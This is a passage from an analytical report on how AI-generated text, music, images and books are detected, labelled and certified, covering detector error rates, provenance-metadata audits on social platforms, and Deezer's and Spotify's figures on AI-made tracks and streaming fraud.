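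Most of these tests used English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 caught 71 percent of a set of AI texts in other languages, and the open detector caught 36 percent. A distributor with an international catalogue would therefore check its English books more thoroughly than the rest.

Two good detectors can also disagree about real articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. Nobody knows who wrote those articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right. The label a publisher received for them would have depended on which detector it used.

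### People as detectors

People are generally bad at spotting AI text on their own, as Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review (*Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*), but some who often use chatbots for writing are good at it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked readers to label 300 articles as human or AI. The majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was right on 299 articles, though none of the five had special training for the task.

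Jabarian and Imas accept that experts can identify AI-generated text but doubt that this works for large volumes. If five readers each spent five minutes on an article at $20 an hour, the check would cost more than $8. A small publisher with fifty manuscripts a month could afford that, but an open-upload service could not afford it for every upload and might keep such a panel for appeals.

Listeners seem to have far fewer clues to judge by. DW reports a study by Deezer and the market researcher Ipsos in which 97 percent of respondents could not tell wholly AI-made tracks from human ones. Deezer has an interest in that result because it had built its own detector. The figure may also sound worse than it is. If failing meant misjudging at least one of the three tracks they heard, people who guessed would still have failed 87.5 percent of the time.

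Listeners also wrongly suspect musicians of using AI. Lee Neitzel, an American musician with more than thirty years in the business, asked 210 strangers what they thought of his remake of "Did It Wrong", a song from 2010. About a tenth of the responses mentioned AI, and some people doubted that he had made the song at all, according to the Chinese music outlet 音乐先声, in *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026). Volunteers who compile public lists of AI music combine software with their own listening. One of them told 404 Media that he reviews every submission by hand and that false positives will still happen.

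### Music detectors and the complaints of autumn 2026

Many music generators work with a compressed code for sound, which a decoder turns back into audio. Decoders leave faint, regular marks in the sound's frequencies. In January 2025, Deezer's researchers described a detector that uses these marks. They passed ordinary recordings through such decoders and trained a classifier to tell each original from its copy. The two versions differed only in the decoder's effects, so genre and mood could not help the classifier. It was right 99.8 percent of the time.

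The researchers warned against reading too much into that score. It applies to further copies from the same decoders, and a detector can miss music from a generator with a different decoder. Nakajima and Mizuno found the same problem in text. It may be worse in music, where a small technical change in the generator can remove the marks that the detector relies on.

Commercial music tools usually give a percentage as well. *Why AI Music Detection Matters in 2026*, by the toolmaker TrackVerifier, criticizes most of its rivals for returning a verdict without reasons. In September 2026 SubmitHub, a service through which musicians pitch songs to playlist curators and blogs, announced that it would block tracks rated at least 85 percent likely to be AI-made from its main promotion services. Hypebot reported the cost in *SubmitHub Will Give Up 10% of Its Revenue* (2026). Only a trial on songs of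 known origin could establish how many blocked songs are human-made, and the 85 percent threshold does not mean that 15 percent are.

In early November 2026, the American trade publication Digital Music News published two articles on songs wrongly flagged as AI-generated. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) relays the first, which named SubmitHub, Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud as tools that had produced false positives. The tools wrongly flagged electronic music most often, including tracks from the 1980s, but also darkwave and post-punk songs. Drum machines, sequencers and altered vocals all seemed to raise the risk. Four days later, *Human Enough?* (King, 2026) added that platforms can treat a detector's estimate as a verdict, even though a score of "93% human" is strong.

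The 1980s tracks are the best evidence here, because AI music generators of the present kind did not exist then, so any AI flag on those tracks must be a mistake. Boisvert doesn't report how many songs were tested or how many results were wrong, so her account shows that errors happen and suggests where they cluster, but gives no error rate. The pattern is plausible because a synthesizer playing a programmed loop produces very regular, machine-made sound.

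Other reports concern single cases. Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026) reports that the distributor TuneCore flagged a song by the Jamaican dancehall veteran Papa Michigan, who responded by posting pictures of the studio and the musicians who had played on it. Earlier, in April 2026, TuneCore questioned a new record by Zao, an American metal band and its customer for over ten years. Zao published its recording files, but at first could not reach anyone at TuneCore who could explain the decision. In *The AI Purge Has Begun*, Gouveia (2026) makes similar complaints about DistroKid's removals. The distributor iMusician now publishes advice for artists whose songs a detector has wrongly flagged.

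Such cases show how an error can harm a musician, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because musicians who did use AI may complain too, and many whom a detector wrongly flagged may never go to the press. SubmitHub's own data allow a rough bound. *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the company's detector found AI in 38 percent of a million tracks in July 2026, and that 31 percent of the makers denied using it. If that means 31 percent of the makers of flagged tracks, there were about 118,000 denials. For all of them to be honest, the detector would have to flag about 16 percent of human tracks. That seems unlikely, but even a rate of 1 percent would mean several thousand honest denials.

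### What a small error rate does to a large catalogue

A false positive rate is hard to interpret without the base rate. Pappas (2026), in *Generated AI Music is Going Mainstream. Detection Should, Too*, cites Deezer's figure for April 2026 of 75,000 wholly AI-made tracks a day, or 44 percent of deliveries. That leaves about 95,000 other tracks a day. A detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would wrongly flag about 950 of them every day, or nearly 350,000 a year. At 0.1 percent, it would wrongly flag about 95 a day.

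If a publisher receives 10,000 papers and 2 percent of them, or 200, are AI-made, a detector that catches 95 percent of the AI-made papers correctly flags 190. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 human papers. About a third of the flagged papers are therefore written by humans.

In the symbols of the filtering condition, the share of flags that are correct is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

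| Case (95 percent detection) | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 songs a day, 44% AI-made | 1% | 71,250 | 950 | 1.3% |
| | 0.1% | 71,250 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 papers, 2% AI-made | 1% | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| | 0.1% | 190 | 10 | 5% |

The music service makes far more wrong flags in total, but each of its flags is much more likely to be right. It could reasonably act on a flag and offer an appeal, if it employs enough people to hear hundreds of appeals a day. The publisher should treat a flag from the 1 percent detector only as a reason to write to the author.

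An overall error rate also doesn't show which makers are wrongly flagged most often. If electronic music made up a tenth of human uploads and received all the wrong flags, an overall rate of 0.1 percent would be 1 percent for electronic musicians. Makers who submit many items also run a greater risk. If each song had a 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged and the errors were independent, a ten-song album would have nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one wrong flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports the same effect among university applicants, each of whom submits several essays.

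### Work that is partly AI-made

These rates all come from tests that treat an item as made entirely by a human or entirely by AI, but a growing share of items are a mix of both. Desai and colleagues separate a text's ideas, meaning what its author decided to say, from its prose. A person may write up a chatbot's plot in her own words, or a chatbot may polish a person's argument. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the origin of ideas correctly about 90 percent of the time, far below the accuracy of the best detectors on wholly AI-written prose.

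Definitions of AI prose also differ between detectors and tests. In the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used, any human text that had passed through a chatbot counted as AI prose, even in a set where the lightest edits changed a median of 2 percent of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. The researchers left Pangram out of that part of the comparison because the difference in definitions would have been counted as an error.

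Translated books are even harder to classify. If a Portuguese novelist writes a book herself and has a chatbot translate it, the chatbot produces every English word, but the story, characters and order of events are hers. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* reports that the model card for Pangram 4.1, its maker's description of what the software is for, lists AI translations as out of scope. A distributor that ran the English edition through the detector would get a score but couldn't use it to determine who wrote the novel.

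A distributor that counts a detector's "mixed" label as AI use, to catch partial use, will wrongly accuse more people who used no AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* measured false positives on essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero and Pangram both had very few when only the plain "AI" label counted. Pangram wrongly flagged far more essays when "mixed" also counted. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the test counted "mixed" and accepted less confident results.

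Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran Pangram on every submission to its 2026 track for position papers and used the scores to reject 178 of them, or 18.4 percent, without review. Pangram's error rate of one in 5,000 old abstracts makes it unlikely that many of those authors had avoided AI entirely, but it doesn't show how many had written the paper themselves and asked a chatbot to fix the English.

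Interspace Music's *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Finds 31% of Artists Deny AI Use* reports that songs combining human and AI-generated parts have become common. A singer may, for example, record her own voice over AI-generated drums. Cyanite, which makes a music detector, says how to represent partial generation is an area of active research. A distributor has to decide which of these uses it objects to before it can choose a detector or set a threshold.

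### Origin is not accuracy

None of these tests measured whether a text was true, so a flag would not have shown which titles in the "Heat Index" list were invented. Invented sources in a scientific paper appear in the reference list, and Pangram 4.1's model card also puts reference sections out of scope, so checking them requires different tools.

A flag could still help a distributor decide what to examine first, if AI-made items are wrong more often than others. How much it helps again depends on the base rate. Suppose that 20 percent of AI-made papers and 5 percent of human-written ones contain a serious error. The publisher's 10,000 papers would then include 40 faulty AI-made papers and 490 faulty human-written ones. If the editors examined only the 288 papers that the detector flagged, they would find about 43 of the 530 faulty papers, or 8 percent. If 44 percent of the papers were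 AI-made, as in Deezer's deliveries, examining the flagged papers would find about 72 percent of the faulty ones, but the editors would have to examine more than 4,200 papers.

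## Audits of AI labels and provenance records

An AI detector has to infer an item's origin from the item itself. A distributor could skip this inference if the item's maker attached a record of its origin and the record stayed with it. Standards for such records now exist for pictures, video, music and books. Several audits since October 2025 have found that social media platforms lose or ignore many of the records for pictures and video, although the more recent results are better.

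### How a signed record travels

The main standard for pictures and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It calls its records Content Credentials. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the software behind a video generator such as OpenAI's Sora writes a series of statements, called assertions, about each clip. One assertion records that a generative AI model created the clip. Another ties the assertions to that particular file, usually through a hash, a short code that software computes from the file's contents and that changes if they change. The generator's software wraps the assertions into a "claim" and signs it with a digital key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which normally sits inside the file. Anyone with the right software can then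 check who signed the assertions and whether somebody has changed them since.

Editing a file adds to its provenance record. In an example from C2PA's guidance, a newspaper's media desk crops a photograph from a camera that signs its pictures. The cropped version gets its own manifest, which lists the crop and points back to the original.

A provenance record can have a valid signature and still be incomplete. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* gives the example of someone photographing an AI-made picture with a camera that signs its photos. The signed record includes the device, time and place, but it does not mention AI because the camera cannot tell that the picture was AI-made.

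A file's manifest is most at risk when somebody uploads the file. Platforms usually make their own compressed copies for viewers, and the manifest is lost unless the platform's software carries it over. The platform can still read the manifest during upload and show its own label, but it may not do so. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, an online publication, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. If a platform does show a label, it may put it in a description that viewers have to open.

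A screenshot also omits the manifest. Software can still find the manifest in a database if the picture carries an invisible watermark or if a fingerprint of how it looks has been stored. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* recommends combining both with the manifest, since each makes up for a weakness in the others.

### What auditors found when they uploaded marked files

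Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Nine platforms described reading marks embedded in files, and only two offered a way to appeal a wrong label. Published rules do not show what a platform does with uploaded files, so auditors began uploading AI-made files and counting how many received labels.

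For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted one Sora clip, with its Content Credentials intact, to eight platforms. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the clip's description. The same month, Indicator reported a test of 516 posts on five platforms. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app tool.

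Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Labeling depended on the tool that made the file, the platform and the device used for the upload. Some failures began with the generator. Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to output from its meta.ai site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. It used an older metadata field instead, and IPTC, the news industry body that maintains the field, concluded that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube were not checking it.

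In the most recent test, on September 21, 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down a street (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They posted the 17 resulting files wherever the format allowed and checked for labels a day later.

| Audit | What the auditors posted | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video | Eight | 1 of 8 disclosed it |
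| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 labelled (33%); the best was Pinterest, at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files | The same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, 59 uploads | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 36 labelled (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 |

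Instagram's figures of 14 percent in March and 82 percent in September may not be directly comparable, because the two tests used different tools and possibly different ways of uploading, which Indicator had found to affect results. Seventeen files from one account on one day are also too few to rank the platforms.

In the September test, two of the files, from the tool Luma, carried only a visible watermark. Without them, platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65 percent, so they missed about a third of the uploads that carried a machine-readable mark. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. OpenAI's two files carried just as many kinds of mark, but TikTok labelled neither and YouTube missed the video, although both platforms list C2PA metadata among the signals they use. This pattern looks more like the result of incomplete software than of an unsolved technical problem.

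When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still find. This supports the case for watermarks, because a clip saved from one platform and posted on another will usually arrive without its provenance manifest. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label back into the downloaded files.

These tests are easy for a platform, since the auditors uploaded files straight from the generator without trying to hide their origin. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined what ordinary users post, collecting 10,722 posts, mostly by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". Three of the researchers examined a random 500 by hand. Among the 400 that came from searches on such sensitive subjects, they found 43 deepfakes, meaning fabrications that a viewer could take for real. Platforms had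 labelled 14 of them, or 33 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about a fifth to just under a half. The median number of views across all the deepfakes they found was 160,000.

The researchers counted a post as fabricated only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they could not identify as fabricated carried a platform's AI label. Either the platforms had information the researchers lacked, or the labels were wrong. The upload test cannot settle this because it included no human-made files, so it could not measure how often platforms wrongly label such files as AI-generated.

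### Declarations in music and book data

Music and books mostly rely on something simpler, an unsigned metadata field that contains whatever the producer declared.

When a music aggregator delivers a song to a streaming service, it also sends a structured message listing the title, artists, rights and terms of sale. The message follows a standard from an industry body called DDEX. According to DDEX's *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite*, version 4.3.1 of the message added fields for recordings and individual contributions that generative AI made fully or in part.

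LabelGrid's *XML reference*, a music distributor's technical documentation, describes how its software turns an uploader's answers about AI use into labels. The uploader picks one option from a menu about the recording and another from a menu about the composition. The software converts each answer to "None", "Partly" or "All", and the track gets the higher of the two values. "Minor AI assistance only" and "AI generated material portions" both become "Partly", so the streaming service can't tell from that field which one the uploader chose. The album gets the highest value among its tracks and its cover art. An album of ten songs made without AI but with an AI-generated cover is therefore marked "All", although each song is marked "None". A service that displayed only the album's value would mislead its listeners.

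The streaming service then has to accept the field and display it. According to We Rave You (2026), a declaration made at DistroKid now appears in Spotify's song credits, and Spotify adds nothing there from its own detection. YouTube lists support for message versions 3.4 to 3.8 and 4.3. If that list is exact, distributors have to send a version without the AI fields, so the declaration doesn't reach YouTube.

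Record companies want a simpler label that listeners can see. Smithsonian Magazine describes a proposal from two of their trade bodies to put a capital "AI" on songs whose creative elements are entirely or mainly AI-made, including any song with an AI lead vocal. A human band with an AI singer would be labeled "AI" under that proposal but only "Partly" in LabelGrid's track field. To apply the public label correctly, a service would have to read the message's list of contributors, which can name generative AI as the vocalist.

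The equivalent standard for books is ONIX, the format in which publishers send details of their titles to shops and libraries. EDItEUR, which maintains it, already had codes for synthetic voices, and in 2023 it added one for AI contributors in general. Publishers enter a code together with the contributor's role. If a publisher enters the role "read by" and the code for a synthesized female voice, the Swedish book-subscription service Nextory shows subscribers "Female (Synthesized voice)". Its competitor Storytel prefers publishers to put the AI's role in the contributor's name as well, as in "Jane Smith (AI author)".

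Nextory and Storytel rely on the threat of removal rather than on checking books first. Nextory's policy leaves responsibility for a book's content entirely with the publisher, but its staff may deactivate AI-narrated titles that lack a declaration. Storytel reserves the right to take down undeclared AI works without telling the publisher. The threat is more credible for narration than for writing, because subscribers can often hear that a voice is synthetic, while most readers are bad at recognizing AI prose. This may be one reason why Rakuten Kobo, in *AI Narration*, welcomes AI narrators if the publisher declares them but reserves further rights over books that AI wrote.

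### Who sees the declaration

These are all forms of self-declaration. No one verifies the answer when the producer gives it, and the forms differ mainly in who sees it.

Some distributors ask whether a work is AI-generated but don't share the answer with readers or libraries. Amazon, for instance, asks self-publishing authors whether AI generated their content but does not show shoppers the reply. Private disclosure probably gets the most honest answers, because authors lose no readers by telling the truth. The distributor learns how much AI work it carries, and if an author lies, it can remove them for breaking the disclosure rule without having to judge the book.

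ONIX and DDEX pass the AI disclosure to the next buyer, who can filter on it, as libraries do when they block titles that publishers have tagged on Hoopla. BookNet Canada's *Aspects of AI in ONIX* (2023) calls openness with trading partners more realistic than avoiding AI, and argues that reputable publishers should identify their AI-based books because some resellers limit or ban them. But these restrictions also give other publishers a reason not to disclose, since flagging a book can lose them those resellers and leaving it unflagged has no penalty unless somebody finds out.

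The temptation to hide AI use is greatest when labels are public, since some studies find that audiences engage less with posts marked as AI. False public labels also reach the most people. Spotify's labels for AI-generated artists, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, rely on self-declaration, the company's own checks and listener reports, and artists can appeal a label they believe is wrong. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube lets creators remove a label that comes from its internal detection system but not one based on a more reliable signal, which is a sensible distinction.

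Some uploaders fail to declare AI use without intending to deceive. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2025 study of videos whose makers had added an AI hashtag, which found that only 52 percent of those on YouTube Shorts and 38 percent of those on TikTok also carried the platform's AI label. Presumably many of the other makers hadn't noticed the label or hadn't bothered to use it. Requiring everyone to answer a question about AI use before uploading would fix much of this. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) similarly notes, in favour of labelling by uploaders, that it can make disclosure a routine part of publishing. With a compulsory question, uploaders who conceal AI use would also have to make a false statement, which is easier to punish than an omission.

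A declaration can also reach a buyer who overlooks it, as Robin Bradford did with the "Scarlett" audiobook.

There seems to be no published audit of DDEX or ONIX declarations like the audits of social media labels. A researcher could run one cheaply by sending a few dozen songs with AI declarations through several aggregators and counting how many streaming services showed the declaration.

### What a missing label means

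*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) concludes that a missing label is not enough reason to believe that no AI was involved. The generator may never have marked the file, the platform may have removed or ignored the mark, or the maker may not have disclosed using AI.

Figures from Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest, as a rough estimate, that a missing AI label should lower a viewer's suspicion that a post is a deepfake only from 11 percent to 8 percent. Of the 400 posts on sensitive subjects, 43 were deepfakes, or about 11 percent, and platforms had not labelled 29 of them. In the full collection, about 9 percent of posts on such subjects carried an AI label. At that rate, 364 of the 400 posts would have no label, and the 29 unlabelled deepfakes would be about 8 percent of those. Viewers may well lower their suspicion further, since some of the research that Rijsbosch and colleagues review finds that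 labels on some AI items make people more inclined to believe misleading ones without a label.

### Certificates for human-made work

A possible response is to mark trustworthy items instead of trying to identify AI-made ones. Honest makers have every reason to keep such a mark, so this approach needs no cooperation from people who make fakes, who would want to remove any label identifying their goods as AI-made.

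The Authors Guild runs a certification called "Human Authored". According to Literary Hub, authors register, submit their work for third-party verification and sign a licensing agreement that lets them use the mark. Members pay nothing and others pay $10 a title. More than 3,000 authors have certified 5,000 titles. Books by People, a British start-up, certifies publishers instead of single books. Publishers Weekly (2025) reports that the start-up combines human evaluation, text analysis and a review of the publisher's editorial process. An approved publisher gets a stamp for its covers, a certification number and an entry in a public directory.

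Certifying the publisher seems the stronger method because a reviewer of its process can see drafts and editors' comments that don't appear in the finished book. But this method depends on the publisher knowing how its authors write.

A certificate is useful to buyers only if it is harder for dishonest makers to get than for honest ones. The $10 fee is the same for everyone, so verification and the threat of losing the licence have to deter dishonest makers. Verification need not be expensive. At the prices given earlier, $10 would pay for a detector to check a thousand words and for five practised readers to spend five minutes each on the same sample. Copying a stamp onto a cover is easier than passing such a check, so a directory matters. In August 2026 EDItEUR gave ONIX a code for linking a book's record to a third-party certificate. BookNet Canada's *ONIX Codelist 74 released* (2026)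 specifies that the link must lead to a page about that particular book, so a distributor can check it automatically.

Coverage is the larger weakness. Five thousand titles is about one fifteenth of what Hoopla accepted in January 2026, so for now distributors can infer almost nothing from a book's lack of a certificate. If nearly every honest author had one, its absence would be informative, but this would be hard on the few who had not applied. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, told The Washington Post that a similar prospect for photographs and video was a "potential dystopia" in which people must mistrust everything until someone has authenticated it. Photographs also face a practical problem that book covers do not, because platforms that strip provenance records from fakes also strip them from genuine pictures.

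The certificates also differ in what they allow and cover. BookNet Canada notes that some schemes tolerate slight use of AI for ideas, research or spell-checking, and that some do not cover illustrations or AI-narrated audiobooks. A library that accepted every certificate would be applying several standards.

The same ONIX update added a code that publishers can use to declare that a book contains no AI-generated content. The code requires no outside check. A book publisher that bans AI-generated content, as King Features did, could send a false declaration in good faith if a freelancer broke the ban without telling it, as Marco Buscaglia did.

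## Operating records of music streaming services

An uploader's declaration reveals only the AI use that the uploader admits to. Some music streaming services also look for AI-made tracks themselves, and Deezer and Spotify publish totals of the tracks they have flagged, demoted or removed. These self-reported totals run to tens of millions.

### How fake plays take money from other musicians

Suppose a streaming service's shared royalty pool for a month is $1 million and listeners play songs 200 million times, so each play earns half a cent. Someone then has bots play his own tracks 2 million times. The pool stays the same size but now covers 202 million plays. He collects about $9,900, which comes out of the other musicians' royalties. Spotify paid out $10 billion in 2024, so at that scale one percent of plays is worth roughly $100 million a year.

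AI music generators make it affordable to spread fake plays across many songs. Two million plays of ten tracks by an unknown artist would look odd, but 100 plays each of 20,000 tracks would not. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* also describes uploads that last just over 30 seconds, long enough for a play to earn royalties. A bot can play a 31-second track almost 2,800 times a day, compared with 480 times for a three-minute song.

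Michael Smith, an American, used bots and hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs to take more than $8 million from streaming services, according to Vice's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams*. He pleaded guilty. Even with only 200,000 songs, he would have needed an average of about $40 per song.

A streaming service pays out the same pool whether or not some of it goes to fake plays. Its direct loss from a fake play, h in the filtering condition, is therefore close to zero, as is an aggregator's. But the musicians and record companies who lose money supply nearly everything it sells, so they can put pressure on it. When Spotify announced new measures against spam in September 2025, Universal Music Group told Music Business Worldwide that platforms and aggregators must adopt content filtering and penalties for repeat infringers. Aggregators face much less of this pressure.

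### Deezer's count

Deezer has run its own detector on incoming tracks since January 2025. Its figures include only wholly AI-generated tracks, so they normally exclude a song with AI drums and a human singer.

| Date | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all deliveries | Other tracks a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
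| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | About 90,000 |

Deezer has since rewritten its January 2025 announcement to include later figures. The two earliest rows match what Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer* and TechCentral.ie's *Deezer says more than 18% of new content is AI-generated* (2025) reported at the time.

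The last row needs more care because Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), published in July, announces that AI tracks had passed half of all daily deliveries, but its notes limit the claim to peak days. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reported this as more than half of a whole month's uploads. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), published in October, still gave nearly 90,000 tracks a day for Deezer. Either the growth has paused or the company has not updated the number.

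The number of other tracks, in the right-hand column, barely changes apart from a dip in September 2025, so AI-made tracks seem to have added to the usual uploads rather than replaced them. This is also mild evidence that the detector is not missing more AI tracks every month. If it were, the number of other tracks would probably have grown, unless human musicians were uploading less at the same time.

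Only Deezer sees all the tracks delivered to it, so nobody outside the company can check its count. Deezer has also been selling its detector to other companies since January 2026, so it benefits when AI music looks like a large problem that its software can solve. It says the detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks, or fewer than ten a day. Arab News' *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms* describes a tool that lets listeners on about 20 services scan their playlists, but it uses the same detector and would presumably make the same mistakes.

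The best outside support for Deezer's figures comes from its rival Apple Music, whose executives say that more than a third of its uploads are wholly AI-made, according to The Next Web. Apple has no interest in promoting Deezer's software. Many of the same aggregators supply both services, so their shares of AI-made uploads ought to be similar. Apple's "more than a third" is imprecise enough to be compatible with Deezer's figures for 2026.

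Deezer's running total of AI-generated tracks is higher than its daily figures imply. According to Wendel, the company detected more than 42 million such tracks between January 2025 and August 2026 and excluded them from recommendations. Deezer had earlier counted 13.4 million for 2025. That leaves 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day, but the highest daily figure Deezer has published is 90,000. Over the eight months, the gap is at least 6.7 million tracks. A likely explanation is that Deezer rescanned its older catalogue and found tracks it had missed, but the release includes no explanation, so 42 million is not a reliable count of new uploads.

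### What Deezer does with a flagged track

Deezer keeps tracks that the detector flags out of its staff-compiled playlists and algorithmic recommendations. Since June 2025 it has also put a visible label on their albums. The label means that at least one track on the album is wholly AI-generated, which is one reason Deezer could report more than 14 million labelled albums alongside 42 million tracks.

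Deezer says that labelling whole albums makes it harder for uploaders to work out what gave them away, which is plausible because they cannot see which track triggered the label. It also says that this lowers the risk of false positives. That is puzzling, because if one flagged track is enough to label an album, one mistake puts the label on every song.

Deezer stopped storing high-resolution versions of AI-generated tracks in April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. This is one of the few measures that cut the service's own costs. When Deezer detects fake plays, it leaves them out of the royalty calculation, whether a person or a program made the song. Genuine plays of AI tracks still earn royalties.

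In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would also delete AI tracks that had been used for streaming fraud or that nobody had streamed for at least six months. Deezer says most AI tracks delivered to it are never streamed, so the six-month rule could eventually remove most of them.

The rule compounds the effect of demotion. When Deezer hides a track from recommendations, few people find it, and the lack of plays becomes a reason to delete it. A musician whose song the detector wrongly flagged could lose it without any listener having rejected it. At Deezer's claimed error rate, this would happen to few musicians, but they would probably be unknown ones, who depend most on recommendations.

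The newest measure is a listener setting that Deezer promised in October 2026 to release before the end of the year. It will remove AI-generated tracks and albums, and the artists behind them, from a user's search results, one of the main places where someone could still come across a flagged track. The setting is off by default, so AI tracks remain available to anyone who doesn't mind them.

### Why AI tracks get so few plays

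AI-made tracks account for about half of Deezer's uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3 percent of its streams. Their share of streams was about 0.5 percent in September 2025. According to Deezer (2026), up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, "depending on the month", compared with 8 percent of streams across the whole catalogue. News reports often omit "up to" when they cite the 85 percent figure.

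If AI tracks made up 3 percent of streams and 85 percent of those were fake, they accounted for about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points of streams that were fraudulent. At least two thirds of fake plays were therefore of tracks that Deezer had not identified as AI-made. A service that deleted every AI track would still have most of its fraud, unless the fraudsters gave up. A rule against paying for fake plays of any song covers both AI tracks and other tracks.

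The share of streams that are fraudulent is weak evidence for Deezer's conclusion that most AI music is uploaded for fraud. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI tracks, 900 are never played, 90 get two plays each from the maker's friends, and 10 get 102 plays each from bots. Bots account for 85 percent of the 1,200 plays, but only 1 percent of the tracks are fraudulent. Many people who upload AI songs may be hobbyists with no audience.

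Deezer's own policy also raises the fraudulent share of AI-track streams, because demoting AI tracks reduces human listening but doesn't affect bots, which don't need recommendations to find them. For example, if 85 of 100 streams are fake, and recommendations would have raised genuine plays tenfold, from 15 to 150, the fake share would have been 85 of 235, or 36 percent.

The low share of streams is similarly hard to interpret. Deezer attributes it to the exclusion of AI tracks from recommendations. Sam Duboff, who handles music policy at Spotify, gave a different reason for that company's low figures. He told journalists in September 2025 that listening to tracks made mainly from a text prompt was "de minimis" (negligible) because music that takes little effort tends to be poor and doesn't find an audience. Spotify did not yet exclude AI-made artists from recommendations by default, so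 his estimate is somewhat better evidence of a lack of interest than Deezer's figure, although it is unpublished and comes from the company itself. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) likewise reported no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads, but this comparison cannot separate lack of interest from exclusion from recommendations.

A service could separate them with a small trial. Deezer could leave a random one percent of flagged tracks in its recommendations for a month, then compare how often listeners skip them with how often they skip new songs by unknown human musicians. The comparison is needed because most new songs by unknown musicians probably get few plays too.

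### Spotify's 75 million and 50 million

In September 2025, Spotify announced that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" in the previous twelve months. It described the growth of AI tools during that period but did not say how many of the tracks were AI-made. It listed the spammers' tactics as mass uploads, duplicates, tricks to appear in more searches and artificially short tracks. Spammers can use all of these without AI, although AI makes them easier.

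Press coverage has since changed the meaning of the 75 million figure. In July 2026, TechSpot reported that Spotify had removed 75 million AI-generated tracks in 2025 alone. The headline *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'* (Paul, 2026) fits both the original meaning and TechSpot's.

Spotify said in a statement on October 20, 2026 that it had removed over 75 million tracks, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). Spotify gave the same figure a year earlier, so it was probably repeating the old total, and it is unclear how many tracks it removed in the following year.

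TechSpot reports about 100,000 new songs a day, or 36.5 million a year, so the 75 million tracks Spotify removed equal roughly two years of uploads. Unless the daily figure excludes tracks that Spotify rejects immediately, many of the 75 million must have been in the catalogue for some time.

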